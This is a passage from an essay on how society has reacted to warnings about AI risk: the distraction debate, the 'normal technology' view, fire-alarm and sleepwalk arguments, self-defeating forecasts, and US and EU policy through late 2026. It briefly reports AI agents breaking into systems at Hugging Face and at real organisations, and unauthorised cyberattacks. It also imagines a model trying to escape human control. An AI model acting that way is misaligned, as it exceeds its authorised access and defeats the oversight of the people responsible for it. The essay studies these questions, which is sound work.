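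This evidence makes a dramatic collapse in support for work on present harms unlikely, but it can't show what would have happened without the extinction warnings. ChatGPT made every subject connected with AI more popular, so the AI ethics community could have gained followers and money but still received less than it would have without the warnings. The analyst later came to think that the question of distraction mattered little, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would soon agree about how much attention they deserve.

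Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, avoided the problem of the missing comparison by running experiments. They recruited 10,800 people online for three studies between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned each participant to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about immediate harms or all about benefits. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines differed in content but not in tone.

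Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. The last column gives the p-value, corrected for testing many hypotheses. A small value, by convention below 0.05, means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large.

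| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
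| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If frightening headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The only rating that fell was in the second study, where participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce it. The figures Hoes and Gilardi report imply that the true effect there was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, but a very small one remains possible. In every group of the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

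The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe as mixed. But the results are good evidence that ordinary readers who see an article about extinction don't stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They also modestly support one step in the charge that the warnings are marketing. People who read the warnings did come to think AI more capable, at least of causing a catastrophe, though this doesn't show that they would pay more for it.

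Richards and colleagues were mainly worried about regulators, researchers and funders, and the experiments can't show how these groups behave. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose. Reading five headlines once is also very different from a year of news coverage and meetings with executives. The review of research on anthropomorphism also distinguishes individual attitudes from institutional agendas, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Settling the question would require comparing how officials and funders divided their time and money before and after the spring of 2023, ideally in both countries where warnings about AI were prominent and countries where they were not.

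A small piece of evidence from California goes against the distraction theory. In 2024, Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

### AI as normal technology

In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor accused the pause letter's supporters of exaggerating what AI could do. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, developed their view much further and had such an effect that they renamed their newsletter after it. Its argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, so it is harder to refute by pointing to more capable models.

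A guide for readers of AI as Normal Technology restates the argument. A more capable model affects society only after a long chain of events. Developers first have to turn the model into useful products. People then have to learn to use them, and finally companies, laws and institutions have to adapt. Each stage limits how fast this can happen. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks. Because AI's benefits and harms come mostly from its use, people will have many chances to influence them.

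So rapid progress in the laboratory needn't bring rapid change outside it. Many readers warmed to the essay after GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had misunderstood it. They wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the world profoundly, but over decades.

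One of Narayanan and Kapoor's better pieces of evidence is a 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026 by an opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about its effects on society were mostly wrong, which he has conceded.

On catastrophe, they argue that people can keep AI systems under control even if the systems have the wrong goals, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. They also doubt that an AI system could make itself superintelligent by improving its own design, because they think the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie mostly outside the software. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near this. That judgement now looks less safe. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision,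 although the ratings came from Anthropic's own models.

The view can be tested in some ways. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten champion debaters at persuasion and had raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. This casts doubt on the second prediction but may not refute it, since giving to charity isn't necessarily against one's interests.

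Some critics accept much of the "normal technology" view but object to its name. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, an Effective Altruism Forum participant understood Narayanan to expect systems that could replace people in much of their work within a few decades, and thought "normal" was the wrong word for that. Thompson, who admires the essay, contrasts it with the view that AI able to write its own code will start a cycle of self-improvement. The difference matters for policy because someone who expects decades of gradual change can plan to correct mistakes as they appear.

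In *AI is not normal technology* (2026), another critic suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people, himself included, would like it to be true. This is the hype charge aimed at the other side, with wishful thinking as the motive instead of profit, and it has the same limits. Wishful thinking might explain why people accept the argument too easily, but it doesn't show whether the argument is wrong.

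The break-in at Hugging Face is a more substantial challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor, who locate the risks of AI in deployment. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, inside one of the companies best equipped to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the barrier around the agents failed and that people can build better ones. Their case for calm depends on those barriers improving at least as fast as AI systems get better at getting past them.

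## Predictions that society would react too little or too much

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people can keep AI under control is partly a forecast of how people will behave. Every estimate of AI risk contains such a forecast, because the danger depends on what governments, companies and researchers do about it. One way to write this is:

risk = a × (risk with an adequate response) + (1 − a) × (risk without one)

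Here a is the chance that society responds adequately. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 5% with an adequate response and 30% without one. If she is sure the response will be inadequate, her estimate is 30%. If she gives an adequate response a 60% chance, her estimate is 15%. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore differ by a factor of two because they disagree about how society will respond. Before 2023, many members of the AI safety community wrote as though a were close to zero.

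### Waiting for a fire alarm

The best-known argument for expecting a weak response is *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which begins with a 1968 experiment. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

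Yudkowsky's explanation is that people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and so mistake each other's calm for a sign of safety. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave anyway because they know everyone else has heard the alarm too and nobody will think them foolish.

Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, because people could always explain away the latest advance. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mostly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Leading scientists had said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI system seemed truly smart in conversation. Yudkowsky thought none of these things would happen until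 AGI had almost arrived.

Yudkowsky also thought experts could not reliably tell how far away an invention was. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that it was fifty years off. At a conference, most members of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very distant. Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that the panel's confidence about the next few decades did not come from any worked-out model of progress.

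He also didn't expect people to do better after a clearer warning. Under what he called the law of continued failure, a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number won't become competent when a hundred million of those numbers leak.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in a long essay, Grace (2021). She accepted that embarrassment makes groups too slow to react, but doubted that people need an alarm, or that alarms work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed where they were even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She expected embarrassment to slow the growth of concern about AI but not stop it, as evidence accumulated, discussion spread and a few brave people risked looking silly.

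The events of 2023 fit her account better. As Yudkowsky predicted, no single event convinced everyone that AGI was near. But Hinton and Bengio spoke out, and their example made it easier for other worried researchers to do the same. The new chatbots also impressed people in conversation well before most experts would have called them AGI, which was one of the early signs Yudkowsky had ruled out.

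### What the pandemic suggested

Garfinkel and Shah were optimistic largely because they expected gradual progress, which would give people time to learn from small failures. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, questioned whether people would use that time. She used Paul Christiano's definition of "slow takeoff", in which the world's economic output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

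Slow change should allow people to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all three opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them. Governments had dealt with SARS, but its lessons carried over badly to the new virus, which people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, yet most failed to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing capacity. In March 2020, people were still calling the virus "just like the flu".

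During those weeks, people who dismissed the danger looked prudent, and those who wanted early action seemed panicked. Krakovna expected the same with AI, where the danger is less tangible than a disease experts had warned about for years. She was not sure that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

The comparison is loose, because the virus spread across the world in months, while a slow takeoff would last years. When a reader raised this problem, Krakovna agreed that it was unclear how good the analogy was. She thought the response after the virus appeared was most relevant to AI that advances over months, and the world's lack of preparation before 2020 was more relevant to a slow takeoff.

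The pandemic also provides evidence for the other side. Governments reacted late, but then closed schools and borders and paid for vaccines that were ready within a year. Few people in 2019 would have predicted such drastic measures. A later comment under Krakovna's post said that the British government delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because it didn't want to "cancel Christmas", but that governments generally acted faster against Omicron than against the original virus. The commenter hoped that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one.

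### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Stefan Schubert had already described the opposite mistake in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He argued that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to prevent a revolution. Schubert also mentioned predictions about scarce resources and about the Y2K bug, which many people feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000.

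He suggested two causes. First, extending a trend into the future is easier than working out how people will interfere with it. Second, people slide between predicting and warning. "There will be a disaster if nobody acts" may be true and useful, but it becomes a poor forecast if the speaker drops the condition. Speakers have a reason to drop it, because the warning sounds less urgent with a condition that everyone knows won't be met.

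In reply, readers cited disasters that people had foreseen but failed to prevent, such as the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. One objected to counting the Cold War as an averted disaster, since the Soviet Union's peaceful end surprised almost everyone. Another thought that many famous predictions of doom had been media hysteria, so there was never a disaster to prevent. A fair test would require a representative sample of past warnings, which nobody in the discussion had. Even that sample could not include a human extinction, because nobody would be left to study it.

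Schubert concluded that if worried people have this bias, they have some reason to lower their estimates, though other considerations may outweigh it. He also thought it would be dangerous to put less effort into prevention as a result.

In his view, people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster if they can't see it in time, or can't do much about it once they do. Both may be true of AI. A system that behaves well until it is ready to act would be hard to recognise as dangerous, and a company that stops work may lose its lead to a competitor. Someone can therefore accept that sleepwalk bias is common and still expect a weak response to AI.

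### Why some researchers became less worried in 2023

The pause letter, the extinction statement, hearings in the United States Congress, President Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit all came within eight months. Some people in the AI safety community found this more surprising than the new language models. In a forum discussion about how the year had changed people's views, one participant said they had lowered their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from about 30% to about 25%, mainly because governments had started to take AI seriously. This person, who was about to join the British government's new AI Safety Institute, had largely expected GPT-4's abilities but not how much GPT-4 would surprise governments.

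Another participant became less worried because politicians were now willing to discuss ideas they would once have ignored, though shorter timelines partly offset this. This person had also stopped fearing that the whole AI safety community might be cranks, because Hinton and Bengio were on its side.

With the invented figures from the start of this section, a fall from 30% to 25% corresponds to raising the chance of an adequate response from zero to 20%. The two forum comments show that a person could watch AI advance in 2023 and reasonably end the year less worried, if she had previously assumed that nobody would react. Two comments are too few to establish how common such changes were.

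In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023), a researcher at Epoch AI, thought that much of the community had made this assumption, which he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". One of his examples was a story from the year before by the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn. In it, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets the news as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Schubert had commented at the time that this was implausible, because people understand oil spills but would be much more alarmed by harm from a new technology that becomes more powerful every year.

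Barnett thought events had strengthened Schubert's point, because politicians were already reacting to AI while it was still relatively harmless. He attributed part of the mistake to Yudkowsky's "brain in a box" scenario, in which the public has no time to respond. If AI improves visibly over years, researchers can demonstrate its failures and officials can consult them.

He also gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulated world, for example, or alter its internal settings to make it "drunk" and then question it.

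One reader replied that the new policies had not "just happened", because people had worked for them. Barnett believed that the new language models had prompted most of the response, not a special push by effective altruists. He advised worrying less about whether regulation would happen and more about whether it would be good. What caused the response matters for this advice, because if campaigners caused much of it, it might weaken when they turn to other things.

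In the comments on Barnett's essay, another reader suggested that the community had been wrong because many of its members in the San Francisco Bay Area were libertarians who assumed that governments were incompetent and would do nothing. Barnett feared hasty rules more than inaction. He cited a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to get around digital locks even when the copying itself was lawful. Some people blame the law for discouraging research on cryptography.

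### The fear of crying wolf

Other people in the AI safety community worried that the public had listened too early. In June 2023, one of them wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the community's efforts to raise awareness might have been "too successful too soon". This writer thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty. If so, by 2028 people would have seen many of AI's benefits and the kinds of harm that the AI ethics community had described, but no catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 would look silly, and the politicians who had staked their reputations on it would be embarrassed and harder to persuade again as the danger became acute.

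The writer wanted people to keep giving warnings, but to make clear that nobody knew when dangerous systems would arrive and that it might well take more than a decade. They should then explain why some decisions could not wait. The writer also recommended cooperating with the AI ethics community, partly because its members would quite likely look right in five years.

Several commenters doubted that the next decade would be quiet. They argued that even if the most powerful systems were twenty or thirty years away, AI would be doing impressive things in 2033 and people would expect more to follow. The writer called this a strong counterargument. But another commenter thought people could be impressed by AI and still conclude it was safe, because they would enjoy its benefits every day without seeing the large-scale harm they had heard about.

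So far, the commenters who expected AI to keep people's attention have been right. The Associated Press (2026), in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, describes AI systems that solve complex problems on their own and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and reports that warnings about the pace of development are getting louder. The embarrassment the writer imagined for 2028 could still happen.

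Even a long quiet period would not necessarily show that the warnings were mistaken. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states a rule that people follow in aviation and other hazardous work: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If staying in a fire is a thousand times as bad as leaving a building, people should leave when the chance of fire is 1%, even though there will be no fire 99 times out of 100. Each of those decisions to leave is right, but people who judge the rule by the number of fires will think it absurd and may stop leaving. Price's rule therefore doesn't solve the forum writer's problem of keeping people's trust.

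### Bostrom's fear of too much fear

In November 2023, Nick Bostrom raised a different concern in an interview with UnHerd, quoted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023). He had begun to worry that fear of AI might grow until nobody could say anything positive about it, and that society would then never build advanced AI. He thought this would be tragic because any really great future would require machine superintelligence. He also thought that without it, humanity might die out in some other way, for example through synthetic biology.

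Bostrom said in the interview that the best level of concern was slightly higher than the current one, though some commentators presented the interview as a conversion. When asked whether he regretted his focus on risk, he did say yes, and explained that the subject was no longer neglected as it had been for decades. He thought a permanent halt was unlikely, but more likely than a year before, because if attitudes kept changing as fast as they had in the past year for several more years, the result would be close to a permanent ban. He compared public concern to "a big wrecking ball" that nobody can steer precisely.

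Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that never building AGI would be a catastrophe, and said the institute's leaders did too. But he thought society was far more likely to react too little than too much, and that reacting too little would do far more harm. Bostrom and Bensinger seem to disagree mainly about how easily governments could stop AI development and how dangerous it would be to continue. A good deal more alarm is safe if a halt is hard to achieve and even harder to maintain, but campaigners should know when to stop if a halt is easy to start and hard to reverse.

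Rob Miles, who makes educational videos on AI safety, expected society to do both too much and too little, taking dramatic steps that didn't help much and failing to take simple ones that would. The essay that quotes him adds that the better a society directs its response, the less concern it needs, because a few well-designed rules may do more than a general dread of computers.

Critics of the extinction warnings thought governments were already focusing on the wrong danger. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, recalled that faulty AI systems had for years denied people state benefits or asylum. She objected that the Bletchley summit's idea of safety had little to do with such cases. Someone who shares her priorities could say that governments were overreacting to one danger while still neglecting another.

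### A warning that prevents its own confirmation

A warning will look false if it leads people to prevent the harm it predicted. A possible case arose in the first week of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. That same week, the White House maintained that the companies' recent discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Both statements can be true, because replacing encryption takes so long that people have to start before the threat is immediate.

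A forecaster may have no accurate number to announce if officials act on her forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a disastrous breach is 20% if nobody upgrades and 2% if everyone does, and that officials will order the upgrade only if she puts the risk at 10% or more. Any forecast of 10% or more then leads to the upgrade and a true risk of 2%, while any lower forecast leaves the risk at 20%.

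The difficulty is less severe if officials respond in proportion to the risk she announces. If they upgrade half of all systems when she says 10% and all of them when she says 20%, and each upgrade reduces the risk equally, the true risk is 20% − 0.9 × (her announced risk). An announcement of about 10.5% would then be accurate.

The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional predictions. For example, an adviser should say that the risk is 20% if nobody upgrades and 2% if everyone does, so that her forecast stays accurate whatever officials decide.

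Suppose they do upgrade and nothing happens. A critic calls the warning a false alarm, and the adviser says it saved the country. The quiet outcome hardly helps decide who is right. If the adviser was right, the chance of a quiet outcome after the upgrade was 98%, and if there was never any danger, it was 100%. Someone who had thought she was equally likely to be right or wrong should now put her chance of being right at 49.5%. Even if nobody had upgraded, a quiet outcome would have lowered that chance only from 50% to about 44%.

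To learn much more, investigators would need her original forecast, with its conditions, and a list of who upgraded and when. They could then try the suspected attack on a copy of an old system, and look at organisations that upgraded late or not at all. If the attack fails in the test and those organisations came to no harm, the alarm was probably false. If the attack works, and logs show that intruders failed against new systems but got into old ones, the upgrade probably prevented real harm. A similar comparison is why people still argue about Y2K, since some countries that did much less to prepare also had few failures.

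Extinction has no comparison group, because every country would share the same fate. Investigators would have to rely on laboratory tests and near misses, such as a model that tries to escape human control and fails only because its developers added a safeguard after a warning. Without such evidence, people can't tell from humanity's survival whether the warnings of 2023 were exaggerated or helped to prevent a disaster.

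### The political response from 2024 to 2026

Barnett had expected regulation to become stricter as AI became more capable. This roughly happened in Europe in 2024, when the European Union's AI Act became law with duties for the developers of the most powerful models. In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. At the Paris summit that February, a successor to the Bletchley summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

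AI models improved throughout this period, so growing ability alone was not enough to keep governments worried. The retreat resembles what the forum writer had feared, but there is little sign that politicians felt misled by the warnings. A new American president and competition with China are more obvious explanations. The retreat also counts against Bostrom's projection, since he assumed that attitudes would keep moving in the direction they had taken in 2023.

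Concern returned to the centre of American politics in 2026, after AI agents had broken into the systems of real organisations and the leading companies had paused some of their own work. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from that day announces an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

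CNA reports that the companies later set deadlines for the accord at a meeting on 3 December. They agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also said they would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The controls are supposed to monitor whether models behave as intended and stop them from gaining access to other systems in unexpected ways.

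This is more than Yudkowsky's essay would have led people to expect from governments and companies before AGI exists. But he was right in that even successful attacks by AI agents did not produce agreement on what to do. The Associated Press reports that Trump still encourages "self-policing" and resists anything that might slow the industry, while advocates of regulation consider leaving safety to the companies an unacceptable risk. The accord also falls short of Barnett's forecast of legal requirements.

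Congress may provide them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the November elections. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills on the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate these models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require approval before any of these models is released. None of the bills would override stricter state laws.

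A president can veto a bill, however, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Some Republicans support rules for advanced AI, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

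Voters' concerns may also direct the response towards other problems. The law firm cites an exit poll in which 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and notes that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. People who vote against a data centre may be worried about their electricity bills, local water supplies or jobs. Keeping one out of a town doesn't make any AI system easier to control, because the company can build it elsewhere. This looks more like the misdirected reaction Miles expected than the indifference Yudkowsky predicted.

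In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the proposal closest to what Bostrom feared, a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). People in both industry and government were calling for a pause at the time, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). By early December the bill had not become law. Even if it did, a later Congress could repeal it, and it would not bind other countries. The outcome Bostrom feared would require every country capable of building superintelligence to give it up permanently.
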